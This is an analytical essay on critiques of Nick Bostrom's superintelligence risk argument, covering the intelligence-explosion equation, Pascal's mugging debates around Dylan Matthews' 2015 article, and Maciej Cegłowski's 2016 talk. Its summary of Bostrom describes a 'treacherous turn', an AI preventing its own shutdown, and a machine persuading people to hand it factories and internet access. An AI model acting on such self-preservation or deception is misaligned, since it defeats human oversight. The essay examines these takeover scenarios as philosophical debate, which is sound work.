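# The objection that superintelligence risk rests on speculative, unfalsifiable reasoning

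## Bostrom's argument and the three objections to it

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields of thought. Nobody has built one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, argued that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity, and that people should work out how to control it well before they know how to make it. Critics responded over the next two years, and many of them objected to his reasoning more than to any single fact he relied on. They found the case speculative, and some thought no evidence could ever count against it.

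The book came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Also that September, Angela Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014) introduced it through Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence that ends the world because its only goal is to make more paper clips. Earlier writing on the subject had mostly appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books. Miles Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review for the journal *Futures*, judged Bostrom's treatment clearer and more rigorous than any of it. But the book owed much of its fame to readers such as Bill Gates and Elon Musk, who recommended it. Musk also gave $10 million for research on keeping such systems safe, including $1.5 million for a centre led by Bostrom. A series of opinion pieces followed, many of them pointing out how limited AI was at the time.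 Brundage thought they missed the point, since Bostrom's claim was that the safety problem is hard enough to need work decades in advance.

### The argument in six steps

Bostrom builds the argument over seven chapters and draws it together at the start of the eighth. In numbered form, with the confidence he gives to each step, it goes like this:

1. Machines can reach human-level intelligence. Likely: he thinks it "somewhat likely" to happen this century, and gives no date.
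2. They may then pass far beyond it in a short time. Likely, though he does not exclude a rise that takes decades.
3. The first machine to do so may gain decisive power over the world. Likely if the rise takes a few years or less, doubtful if it takes longer.
4. Its goals need not be humane. Possible in principle for almost any goal, and a real prospect unless its makers take special care.
5. Most goals make resources and self-preservation useful. Likely, across a wide range of goals and situations.
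6. So the default outcome may be catastrophe. Plausible: he writes that extinction "could easily" follow.

He presents none of the six as certain.

"Human-level" here means able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Bostrom cites surveys in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He cautions that the samples were small, and he thinks the later dates deserve more weight than the experts gave them. The dates matter little to his argument, because he makes no claim that a breakthrough is near. He relies more on there being several routes, so that if one fails, another may still work. Programmers might write an artificial intelligence from scratch, or engineers might scan a human brain in fine detail and run it as software. Slower methods, such as selecting embryos for intelligence, might produce smarter scientists, who then build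 the machine.

The idea of a sudden rise goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In a passage from 1965 that Bostrom quotes, Good observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every such activity could therefore design better machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion: a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines improving their own design. Bostrom turned this into a rough equation:

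rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the machine supplies more than everyone else combined, so each gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance stays at a constant k and the machine applies all its intelligence, I, to improving itself, then dI/dt = I/k, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls in proportion to 1/I while outsiders contribute a constant effort c, then dI/dt = (c + I)I, and growth is faster than exponential. In Bostrom's worked case, a system that had been doubling in ability every 18 months doubles again in 7.5 months after the crossover and is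 a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months.

At 18 months that formula gives infinity, which means only that the model has broken down by then. Bostrom offered both cases as illustrations. The result depends on how recalcitrance changes near the human level, where he gave reasons to expect it to be low. A project with a working program could buy more computers to run it on, and a machine that read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed could get through the Library of Congress in weeks. But he conceded that nobody had a good account of how recalcitrance changes, and the equation cannot produce a forecast without one.

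Other researchers doubted this step early on, and Brundage collected three of their objections. Katja Grace, a researcher who had analysed the book, found surprisingly little evidence that technologies progress faster when they receive more funding, a proxy for effort. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that the problems might get exponentially harder, in which case recalcitrance would rise and extra computing power would help little. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many separate tasks, so there is no single thing to improve, and he could not see how one project would outpace the rest of the world. These objections don't refute Bostrom, and Bengio himself said that people could make only informed guesses about the matter. But Brundage, a sympathetic reviewer, concluded that an explosion was a possibility worth studying, a much weaker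 claim than Bostrom's that a takeoff, if it happens, will likely be explosive.

The speed of the rise determines how far ahead the leader gets. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. He looked at six technologies that the Cold War superpowers raced to build, from the fission bomb to the missile with several warheads, and found that the follower trailed the leader by about one to 60 months. A rise lasting days would be over before a rival six months behind had started. Even a rise lasting a year might give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. If a machine needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach full superintelligence, the leader finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover. If the rise takes decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time, with none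 of them dominant.

The rest of the argument concerns the goals a superintelligence would use its power to pursue. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a machine could have a great deal of that skill while its only goal was to calculate the digits of pi. The thesis concerns only what is possible, and the people who build the machine could try to give it better goals. To show why the possibility is worth fearing, Bostrom adds the engineering claim that a programmer can easily write code that counts digits of pi but can hardly begin to write code that measures human flourishing. Without special effort, then, the first superintelligence may end up with some crude goal. Much of the argument depends on this prediction about how people will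 build AI, and the orthogonality thesis alone cannot support it.

Bostrom argues that even a machine that only calculates pi could be dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. He lists five such means: staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and gaining resources. The machine stops producing digits if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it places no value on its own existence. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* gives the example of an off-switch, which a superintelligent agent could presumably foresee and guard against. More computers would also let the machine calculate more digits. Bostrom acknowledges that an agent among rivals of similar strength might lose more than it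 gains by seizing resources, and that an observer who knows which means an agent will find useful still cannot tell what it will do to get them.

Human beings are made of matter the machine could use, depend on land and energy it could put to other uses, and might try to stop it. Bostrom combines these points with the machine's overwhelming power to reach his conclusion. He doesn't assign it a probability, and he admits "loose ends": the makers might keep the machine from gaining a decisive advantage, or give it goals that people could accept. He discusses whether they could in later chapters.

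Bostrom also hedged the book as a whole, writing in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong" and that he might have missed something that would invalidate some or all of his conclusions. He still thought the alternatives in the literature were substantially worse, including the default view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now. A critic who finds a weak chapter therefore adds little to what Bostrom had already conceded, and still has to show that ignoring superintelligence is the better choice. But because his admission is so broad, it doesn't help readers identify the weak steps in his argument.

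### Three objections

One objection was that the argument has too many premises. Each may sound reasonable by itself, but the catastrophe depends on all of them being true, so it can still be improbable. An argument with this structure is called conjunctive. For example, a guest might reach a wedding on time only if the train leaves on schedule, the bus waits and the taxi turns up. If each has a 90% chance, independently of the others, the guest has about a 73% chance of arriving on time.

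Critics also distrusted any reasoning in which so many future lives are at stake that even a minute chance of saving them seems to outweigh every ordinary good. Such reasoning uses expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A £1 raffle ticket with one chance in 200 of a £100 prize has an expected value of 50p. If the prize is £1 million and the odds are one in 500,000, the expected value is £2, more than the ticket's price, although the buyer will almost certainly win nothing. In the extreme case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a tiny probability of an astronomical payoff determines a decision that common sense would settle the other way. Bostrom did give an astronomical figure, at least 10^58 future lives if the observable universe holds no other civilizations. But he writes that the risk would deserve serious study even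 at a "moderately small probability", and adds that nobody knows it to be that small. A moderately small probability is still far higher than one in a trillion.

The remaining objection was that nothing could prove the argument wrong. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The claim that a mouse lives in a kitchen and never leaves a trace is unfalsifiable, because finding no trace is what its believer expects. Critics saw a similar problem in Bostrom's "treacherous turn", a scenario in which an AI behaves well while weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough. Good behaviour fits a safe machine and a dangerous one equally well, so it would not count against the scenario.

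An argument can have any one of these faults without the other two. A builder's schedule depends on a long chain of conditions, but the stakes are modest and the completion date will show whether it was right. The case for tracking asteroids rests on a small chance of vast damage, but it takes few steps and astronomers can check it with telescopes. The claim about the invisible mouse can't be tested, but it needs only one premise and has no stakes.

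The objections also need different answers. A defender of Bostrom can answer the complaint about premises by showing that they are probable, or that several routes lead to the same outcome. Neither reply identifies an observation that would count against him, which answering the complaint about evidence requires. If the risk turns out to be several per cent, the comparison with Pascal's mugging fails, however many premises went into the estimate. The objections can also conflict. A critic who cites the modest abilities of existing AI as evidence against an intelligence explosion has granted that evidence can bear on the question.

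None of these objections implies that superintelligence is impossible. An unlikely conclusion can still turn out to be true, and so can one that nobody yet knows how to test. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski raised all three in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, but he also accepted that no physical law limits intelligence to the human level. To rule out superintelligence, a critic would need a different kind of argument, perhaps that the mind depends on something a computer cannot copy.

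## Dylan Matthews in 2015: tiny probabilities and astronomical stakes

Pascal's mugging began as an unsolved puzzle about how an AI should reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posed it in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside this universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, all threes, 7.6 trillion levels high. The stranger's number, with a fourth arrow, is incomparably larger again.

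Nobody should believe the stranger, but it is hard to say how improbable his story is. One formal answer, Solomonoff induction, halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A very short program can describe 3^^^^3, so the stranger can multiply his victims enormously by adding a symbol or two, while the probability of his story falls only slightly. An AI that multiplied the number of victims by the probability and acted on the result would pay him, and tiny chances of this kind would override all its other goals.

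Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of "rationality" than pay the mugger, but he admitted that he couldn't state the rule he was following. He considered treating a hypothesis as less likely the more computation it needs. That rule would let him dismiss the mugger's threat, but it would also imply that the galaxies are probably lights on a painted backdrop, which would take far less computation than real galaxies. He ended without a solution and asked philosophers for one.

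*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the puzzle as a three-page dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal ten times the value of his wallet tomorrow if he hands it over now. Pascal gives him one chance in 1,000 of keeping his word. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value, and Pascal replies that he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much harder to believe than a promise of 100. Then the mugger claims magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep a promise of any size. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16, so his disbelief can no longer grow with the size of the promise. The mugger offers 10^18 happy days for a wallet worth one happy day, an expected gain of nearly 100 days. Pascal has said that he maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on it, so he hands the wallet over. Bostrom offers no solution and doesn't recommend paying.

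### A weekend at Google

Effective altruists try to use evidence to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, knew them mainly as people who took highly paid jobs so they could give to global health charities, and he had written about them sympathetically. He had also read *Superintelligence* and interviewed Bostrom. In the summer of 2015 he went to the Effective Altruism Global conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, where Bostrom, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Nate Soares of MIRI discussed AI on the main panel.

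In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews reported with concern that a movement which had started with global poverty was turning to computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse, and that several people at the event had called poverty a "rounding error" by comparison. The blogger Scott Alexander thought Matthews had partly misjudged the proportions, arguing in *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015) that people used to seeing a popular view dominate will mistake equal treatment of an unpopular one for a takeover.

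Matthews objected more specifically to the common response to his doubts, that even a very small chance of reducing the risk from AI outweighs anything poverty relief can do because 10^52 future people are at stake. He replied that the same logic could defend almost anything. In his example, a wizard announces that humanity is about to go extinct unless someone gives him $10 to cast a spell. By that logic, a listener who thinks the wizard is almost certainly lying should still pay, since by Matthews' reckoning the $10 saves 10^32 lives in expectation. He pointed out that Bostrom himself had described this problem. The blogger Ball (2021) reprinted the passage with approval in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*.

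Alexander thought the movement seldom used the argument from tiny probabilities and astronomical stakes, and didn't depend on it. But another conference attendee, commenting on one of the replies to Matthews, reported hearing it there too. Two people's accounts are enough to show that Matthews hadn't invented the argument, but not how many of the people working on AI risk relied on it.

### The calculation

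The number came from Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He estimated that humanity's future might hold 10^54 years of human life, or 10^52 lives of 100 years each (a millionth of the figure in his book), if people learn to travel between solar systems and run human minds on computers. He then supposed the estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, and asked what it would be worth to cut the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point.

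A percentage point is 10^-2 and each billionth is 10^-9, so the cut in risk is 10^-20. The calculation is:

10^52 lives × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

Bostrom wrote that the reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^11 × 10^9, or 10^20. A reader asked about this sentence from the 2013 paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, and another user confirmed that the correct product is 10^30. The error is in Bostrom's paper, and Matthews copied the sentence correctly. But Matthews's paraphrase shrank the result further. He wrote that the reduction would save 100 billion *more* lives than preventing a genocide of a billion people, where Bostrom had written 100 billion *times* as many.

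The gap makes no difference to Bostrom's conclusion, because either figure dwarfs the number of people who have ever lived, and he understated his own case. In a more cautious version in the same paper, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. That implies 10^16 future lives, which would still put preventing extinction far ahead of most other causes. But the slip supports a suspicion that errors in this kind of calculation are hard to notice. A writer can lose a factor of ten billion without the result seeming wrong to readers, because nobody has an intuitive sense of the difference between 10^20 lives and 10^30.

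Matthews objected mainly to the other number, the probability. If a $1,000 gift to MIRI lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 10^-17, then with 10^52 lives at stake it saves 10^35 lives in expectation, and no other charity comes close. If it lowers the chance by only 10^-65, it saves a ten-trillionth of a life, and the donor would have done more good by buying bednets. Matthews had no faith that anyone understood the risk well enough to tell these two cases apart. He wrote that people were making the probabilities up and that the numbers made their beliefs look more precise than they were.

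### A tornado, a meteorite and two lottery tickets

Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, replied that people can tell the two cases apart, because 10^-65 is an absurd number. He illustrated it with a story about a researcher who is about to switch on a hostile superintelligence, giving rough odds for each event. A tornado sucks the researcher into the air (10^-12 in any given second), where a meteorite hits him (10^-16). He survives landing on a roof, but terrorists blow up the building (10^-15). A newspaper then lands on his face, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders are the presidential candidates (10^-4) and have tied (10^-2). Its lottery numbers match the ticket in his pocket, a week after he won the same lottery (10^-16 for both wins). Multiplied together, these odds come to 10^-65. Anyone who gives a research grant a 10^-65 chance of helping is claiming that this story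 is about as likely to come true.

Alexander misread Matthews' smaller number as 10^-66 and concluded that the accident was ten times as likely as a useful donation. Matthews' own product shows that he meant 10^-65, which makes the two equally likely, but Alexander's point still holds. He argued that made-up numbers can still be useful if the conclusion holds for every number a reasonable person might make up. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had estimated that a doctor adds about four years of healthy life a year by treating patients, and could add 300 by earning $150,000 and giving a tenth of it away. Even if the figure of four were too low by a factor of 50, giving would still add more.

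Matthews did pick a ridiculous number, but Alexander's test helps the wizard as much as it helps MIRI. Nobody could defend a 10^-65 chance that the wizard is telling the truth either, and at any chance better than 10^-52 the $10 saves at least one life in expectation. Alexander wrote that people have to stretch their own credulity to find numbers at which Bostrom's argument fails. Matthews saw this as the defect in the argument, because when the stakes are that high, every believable probability gives the same answer.

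The accident in Alexander's comparison is also a different kind of thing from the benefit of a gift. The accident is an event made up of possible steps, so it has some positive probability. The value of a gift depends on how much it reduces the probability of catastrophe. That reduction can be arbitrarily small, zero if the money pays for a paper that would have appeared anyway, or even negative. So the rule that nothing is ever as unlikely as 10^-65 doesn't set a minimum value for a donation.

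Alexander argued that effective altruists agree to consider trusting the arithmetic even when the result is strange, and that someone who is free to lower the probability until the strange result goes away has given that up. He also noted that the argument applies to asteroid impacts, whose odds astronomers can estimate fairly well. But he didn't fully follow the arithmetic in practice either. He admitted that less than a third of his own donations went to causes connected with existential risk, and that he could justify the limit only as a way of staying sane.

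### Uncertainty and scepticism

Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015) tried to answer Matthews without relying on the astronomical numbers. Matthews had spent about a paragraph on his doubts about the risk itself, asking whether human-level AI is possible, whether intelligence would be enough to give a machine power over people, whether AI might remain a mere tool, and what it would mean for a machine to be friendly. Carey answered each briefly. He cited surveys in which AI researchers put even odds on human-level AI somewhere between 2035 and 2050. He argued that humans dominate other animals through intelligence, and that software already trades in financial markets and controls military drones. A sufficiently powerful tool, he wrote, would let whoever held it dominate everyone else. On friendliness, he wrote that MIRI researchers had already worked on the question and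 would probably return to it.

Carey's main point was about what doubt should do to a probability. A person who doesn't know whether a claim is true should put it somewhere nearer 50% than 10^-15, and Matthews, he thought, had mistaken deep uncertainty for deep scepticism. This is right about the four doubts. Even four independent coin tosses all come up heads 6% of the time, and a 6% chance of disaster is nothing like the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion. (Whether the argument has many more links than four is a separate dispute.)

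It is much less clear that the point applies to the donation. A person can be wholly uncertain whether superintelligence is dangerous and still have excellent reasons to think that $1,000 won't change the outcome. One commenter who defended Matthews made this objection, writing that obviously nobody should give a $1,000 gift a 25% chance of success, but that it is far from clear how low the reasonable estimates go, and whether the gift is a good one depends on that lower limit. Another asked Carey for evidence that anyone had a credible chance of altering the result. Carey called this the harder question. He listed some theoretical work, millions of dollars from wealthy donors, a popular book and meetings with the British and German governments, and conceded that none of it yet showed how to build a safe machine.

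To fill the gap, Carey borrowed a comparison from Rob Wiblin, another speaker at the conference. In his 2012 post *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, Wiblin estimated that a volunteer on an American presidential campaign has between one chance in 100,000 and one in 10 million of swinging the result. The payoff is large because a president has great power, yet nobody calls volunteering a Pascal's mugging. Carey thought it would take a great deal of argument to show that work on AI safety has much worse odds than that. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks, so a risk of that size should raise no special worry about muggings.

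Wiblin's comparison defeats one version of the objection. If low odds and a high payoff were enough to discredit a project, they would discredit campaigning too. But a campaign volunteer's odds can be estimated from evidence. Elections happen every four years, officials publish the margins, and a volunteer can be fairly sure that knocking on doors for a candidate helps that candidate. There are no past superintelligences from which to estimate what a safety researcher adds. Commenters in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* also had other objections to such comparisons. One pointed out that voters help keep democracy going even when their single vote changes nothing, and that a cancer researcher at a leading institution has a decent chance of a real breakthrough.

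### What one donor adds

Matthews and his critics were partly talking about different probabilities. At the conference Bostrom had told the audience that their chance of making a difference to AI risk was "low", and Matthews, among others, took him to mean that the risk itself was remote. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) includes Bostrom's correction that he meant any one person in the audience was very unlikely to save the world. He too compared the work to volunteering in a presidential campaign. MIRI itself thought catastrophe was highly probable if nobody acted to prevent it. It said it would turn to other urgent research if it thought the risk very unlikely, and that it did not want people to donate "just in case".

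MIRI also quoted Yudkowsky, who by 2013 had renounced all arguments about existential risk that multiply tiny probabilities by large impacts. He argued that when thousands of people contribute to a large effort that will either succeed or fail, each can only slightly raise its chance of success, and weighing those small increases is ordinary budgeting. In his view, the reasoning becomes Pascal's Wager only if the whole effort has a tiny chance of success and someone cites the size of the prize to end the discussion.

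Some invented figures show what this changes. Suppose that $1 billion of research would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and that every dollar helps equally. A gift of $1,000 is a millionth of the budget, so it cuts the risk by 10^-8. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, and none of the 10^52 future lives, the gift saves 80 lives in expectation.

By the figures Alexander took from 80,000 Hours, $1,000 given to a good health charity buys about 20 years of healthy life. If extinction would cost each living person 40 years, giving the $1,000 to AI research is better if it cuts the risk by more than about one part in 16 billion, or 6 × 10^-11. The table shows how much this threshold depends on whose lives the donor counts.

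| Cut in risk from $1,000 | Lives saved, counting 10^52 future people | Lives saved, counting 8 billion living people |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 10^44 | 80 |
| 10^-11 | 10^41 | 0.08 |
| 10^-17 (Matthews' higher figure) | 10^35 | 0.00000008 |
| 10^-65 (Matthews' lower figure) | 10^-13 | effectively none |

A donor who uses the middle column hardly needs to know the probability, but has no way to turn the wizard down. Using the right-hand column makes it easy to refuse him, but the donor then has to know whether the gift cuts the risk by 10^-8 or by 10^-11. Matthews' complaint about the unknowable exponent therefore still applies, over a much narrower range. This seems to me the most defensible form of his complaint, and neither Alexander nor Carey answered it. Carey's fallback of giving future people partial weight doesn't solve the problem. He observed that if each of the next dozen generations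 counts for only a tenth as much as the living, together they outweigh the living. But including them little more than doubles the stakes, which doesn't help a donor whose estimate of the odds could be off by a factor of a thousand.

The argument for acting on AI risk is easier to make for a society than for a single donor. The LessWrong discussion *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* centered on this difference. One reply argued that a high risk is enough to defeat the comparison with a mugging when the question is what society or the American government should do, since a government can plausibly cut the risk by a lot. The reply treated whether one particular person should work on the problem as a separate question.

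Unlike the mugger's victim, a donor to AI research can't be sure that paying won't make things worse. Matthews wrote that the only obvious way to tackle the problem was to do more AI research, which might itself bring on the disaster. Carey answered that people were also lobbying politicians, forecasting the technology and trying to make safety research advance faster than raw capability, and that it would be odd if every one of these increased the danger. That would be odd, but a donor needs the benefits of the work to exceed the harms, and people in the field disagree about which projects do harm. If a gift has two chances in 100 million of preventing a catastrophe and two in 100 million of causing one, its expected value is zero whatever the stakes, and a slight error in either estimate would make it positive or negative.

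The philosopher Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, raised the further difficulty that even if the work does prevent extinction, the long future that follows might be full of misery. Work that makes a long happy future more likely also makes a long miserable one somewhat more likely, and someone who is averse to risk may give the miserable future more weight than it gets in an expected value calculation.

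### Computer scientists and self-interest

Matthews also offered an explanation of why people believed the argument. "At the risk of overgeneralizing," he wrote, the computer science majors had persuaded one another that computer science research was the best way to save the world. He connected this with the movement's membership, which was mostly white, male and employed in technology. (Maciej Cegłowski would make a related charge of grandiosity the next year.)

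Carey thought critics could dismiss anyone worried about AI, calling them uninformed if they had no training in computer science and self-serving if they did. He also disputed the factual basis for the charge of self-interest. Yudkowsky had set out to build AI and turned to safety when he saw the danger. Bostrom came from philosophy. Russell was already a professor of AI when he took up the problem during a sabbatical.

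Wiblin (2015), in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, added that the first people to worry had mostly been mathematicians, philosophers and researchers who worked across several fields. He had been studying genetics and economics himself, and computer scientists had if anything resisted the idea. He didn't find the belief flattering, because many who accepted it felt helpless, seeing no solution and thinking they weren't qualified to look for one. Physicists were probably the first to worry about nuclear weapons, and nobody thinks they should have been ignored because they were physicists.

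These replies don't show that the believers were unbiased, and Wiblin didn't claim they did. He mentioned one bias that might well have affected them, people's old habit of believing they live at the turning point of history. One commenter suggested a milder reading of Matthews, that computer scientists may be right about the problem but too quick to assume that the solution is more computer science. That version is harder to dismiss because it concerns where the money should go. But even a complete explanation of why people hold a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, and the charge of bias didn't help readers choose between 10^-8 and 10^-11.

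### The retraction

In April 2026, Matthews wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was by then "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. He had left journalism and was working for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which had supported AI safety research for years. A reader who accepted his 2015 argument about self-interest would have to discount his change of mind for the same reason, which suggests that the argument can settle little.

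He retracts his dismissal of the technology. In 2015 he was reassured by the silence of established institutions, because he assumed that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it. He also gives up what he calls a bias against futurism. As he remembers it, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not yet exist, so the argument for powerful AI had to rest on a priori reasoning. He had thought such reasoning unreliable, but now says it "turned out to work shockingly well in this case".

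He doesn't retract everything. He still considers this kind of speculation "fraught with difficulties", and cites the Extropians, an earlier circle of futurists, as people whose predictions went badly wrong. He is still extremely sceptical of forecasts of 30% annual economic growth, though in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright. He also says his error was not failing to adopt a particular estimate of AI's dangers, since the people he had met at the conference disagreed about those dangers then and still do.

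In the essay, Matthews concedes that AI was likely to matter a great deal, as Carey had argued to him eleven years earlier. He doesn't mention expected value or Pascal's mugging. His concession makes it harder to dismiss the risk as a one-in-a-quadrillion fantasy, but it is much weaker evidence of how far a given $1,000 reduces that risk.

He does offer some evidence on that second question by describing the later careers of people he met that weekend. Chris Olah helped to found the study of what goes on inside neural networks and co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, later shaped the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Buck Shlegeris left a job as a software engineer at PayPal and founded the safety group Redwood Research. They clearly had influence, but Matthews picked them because they succeeded. An estimate of what the average attendee or donor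 achieved would have to include everyone whose work achieved nothing. Influence can also be harmful, and someone who fears that safety-minded people have sped up the race to build AI could cite the founding of Anthropic as evidence.

Philosophers are still arguing about the original calculation. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, David Thorstad objects to what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which a defender asks readers to grant only a modest probability that the future is astronomically valuable and relies on the size of the stakes for the rest of the argument. He quotes Richard Yetter Chappell, who holds that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, and a blogger who still starts from Bostrom's figure of 10^52. One per cent is far higher than any probability Bostrom's mugger needed, so the comparison with a mugging is weaker here,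 but the calculation must still include how little a single donor contributes to the outcome. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* returns the puzzle to existential risk, the context in which Matthews encountered it at Google. In the paper, a mugger cites research on existential risk to exploit a descendant of Pascal who also maximises expected value.

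## Maciej Cegłowski's 2016 talk: six premises and eleven objections

Maciej Cegłowski spent much of a 45-minute talk on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous at all, a question Matthews had covered in about a paragraph of his 2015 article. Cegłowski gave the talk on 29 October 2016 at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference for web developers. He is a Polish-American programmer who once worked at Yahoo and has run Pinboard, a paid bookmarking site, since 2009. He had already criticised his own industry in public, arguing in an earlier talk that companies should treat large stores of personal data like radioactive waste.

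Cegłowski told the audience that he wanted to "vaccinate" them against Bostrom's argument, and he did so with a caricature of it. A team builds a robot to tell jokes and improves it until it is funnier than any of them and helps with its own redesign. While they are home for the weekend, the robot rewrites the part of itself that is good at rewriting, and by Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than anyone who has ever lived. It has nothing against people and its goal is just to be funny, but when it greets the researchers with a joke, they die laughing, as does everyone else who tries to talk to it.

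Eleven of Cegłowski's objections take the inside view, judging the case for superintelligence risk by its own arguments. He also took the outside view, judging it by the record of similar claims and the people who make them, and found the believers grandiose and uncomfortably like a religious movement. In December 2016, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow praised the talk on Boing Boing for its "expert puncturing" of AI alarmism. Ten years after the talk, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* still recommended it and singled out an argument about Stephen Hawking's cat.

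### The six premises

Cegłowski started with the premises he thought Bostrom's argument needed. One is that minds exist, so a thinking thing is possible in principle. Another is that the brain is ordinary matter, though extraordinarily complicated, so engineers who knew enough could reproduce its behaviour in electronics. He thought most people would easily accept this second premise. But he noted that the physicist Roger Penrose would disagree, because Penrose suspects that something extra happens in the brain at the quantum level, and that a very religious person might insist on a soul.

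The next premise is that many kinds of mind are possible, including some far more intelligent than any human. Cegłowski's example was that a person who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster. A motorcycle can, but evolution could produce one only by first producing people who build things. Much smarter minds might likewise be possible even if evolution couldn't produce them directly. Cegłowski didn't know whether the smartest possible mind is twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and he said nobody knew how to find out. He also granted that computers have plenty of room to become smaller and faster, since the physical limits on computation are a long way off.

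He accepted these four and presented the other two as things a believer has to believe. The first is that an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, tens of thousands of times faster than a person, and could move into a redesigned version of itself without having to be educated again. The second is that it would want to improve itself, whatever its goals. Cegłowski called this the most "unabashedly American" of the six premises and illustrated it with a picture of the motivational speaker Tony Robbins.

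Cegłowski said that anyone who accepts all six premises gets "disaster", but the premises don't entail that. If they are true, minds much more intelligent than ours are possible, the hardware can support them, and a machine of human ability would try to improve itself at great speed. The machine might still find each improvement harder than the last, a problem Bostrom discussed as recalcitrance, so the premises don't guarantee even an intelligence explosion. An explosion also need not be a catastrophe, since a machine that became superintelligent over a weekend and devoted itself to curing diseases would be consistent with all six.

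Cegłowski's six premises leave out some steps of the argument, which he supplied later in the talk. Straight after the premises, he said that the machine would understand human emotions well enough to talk people into giving it factories, custom DNA or an internet connection. He then said that the AIs in these scenarios are "evil by default", in the way that a plant on an alien planet would probably be poisonous. He thought believers could see only one way out, which was to design values that stay fixed through thousands of rounds of self-improvement. The argument for disaster therefore also requires that the designers fail to do this. Other critics have listed some of these steps explicitly. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a separate premise that some superintelligent agent would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

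With these additions, the argument has at least nine premises. Six of Cegłowski's eleven objections concern the three premises he left off his list.

| Step in the argument | Among the six premises? | Cegłowski's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Minds exist | Yes | None |
| The brain is ordinary matter | Yes | None |
| Minds far smarter than ours are possible | Yes | Vague definitions |
| Hardware can improve much further | Yes | None |
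| A machine mind would work at electronic speed | Yes | Childhood |
| It would improve itself | Yes | The lazy roommate, brain surgery, actual AI |
| Its goals would not include human welfare | No | Complex motivations |
| It could overpower people | No | Hawking's cat, Einstein's cat, the emus, Gilligan's Island |
| Its designers would fail to prevent this | No | None; "Slavic pessimism" supports it |

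Cegłowski now describes the talk on his website as a critique of "hard takeoff scenarios", in which machine intelligence increases very quickly. His premises fit that description well but match Bostrom's argument less closely, because half of Bostrom's six steps concern goals and power.

Matthew Gray answered all eleven objections in order in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (January 2017). He applauded Cegłowski for laying out the full argument and thought Cegłowski had misstated only minor points.

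### What "intelligence" means

Cegłowski complained that "general intelligence" can mean humanlike reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of human behaviour, a gift for language or accurate prediction, depending on the context. He particularly distrusted the idea that intelligence is like processor speed, so that any sufficiently smart mind could imitate a less smart one, however different the two were. Without a definition, he said, nobody even knows whether intelligence can be maximised. He suggested that human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, and that a much smarter being might sink into despair or spend its life in contemplation.

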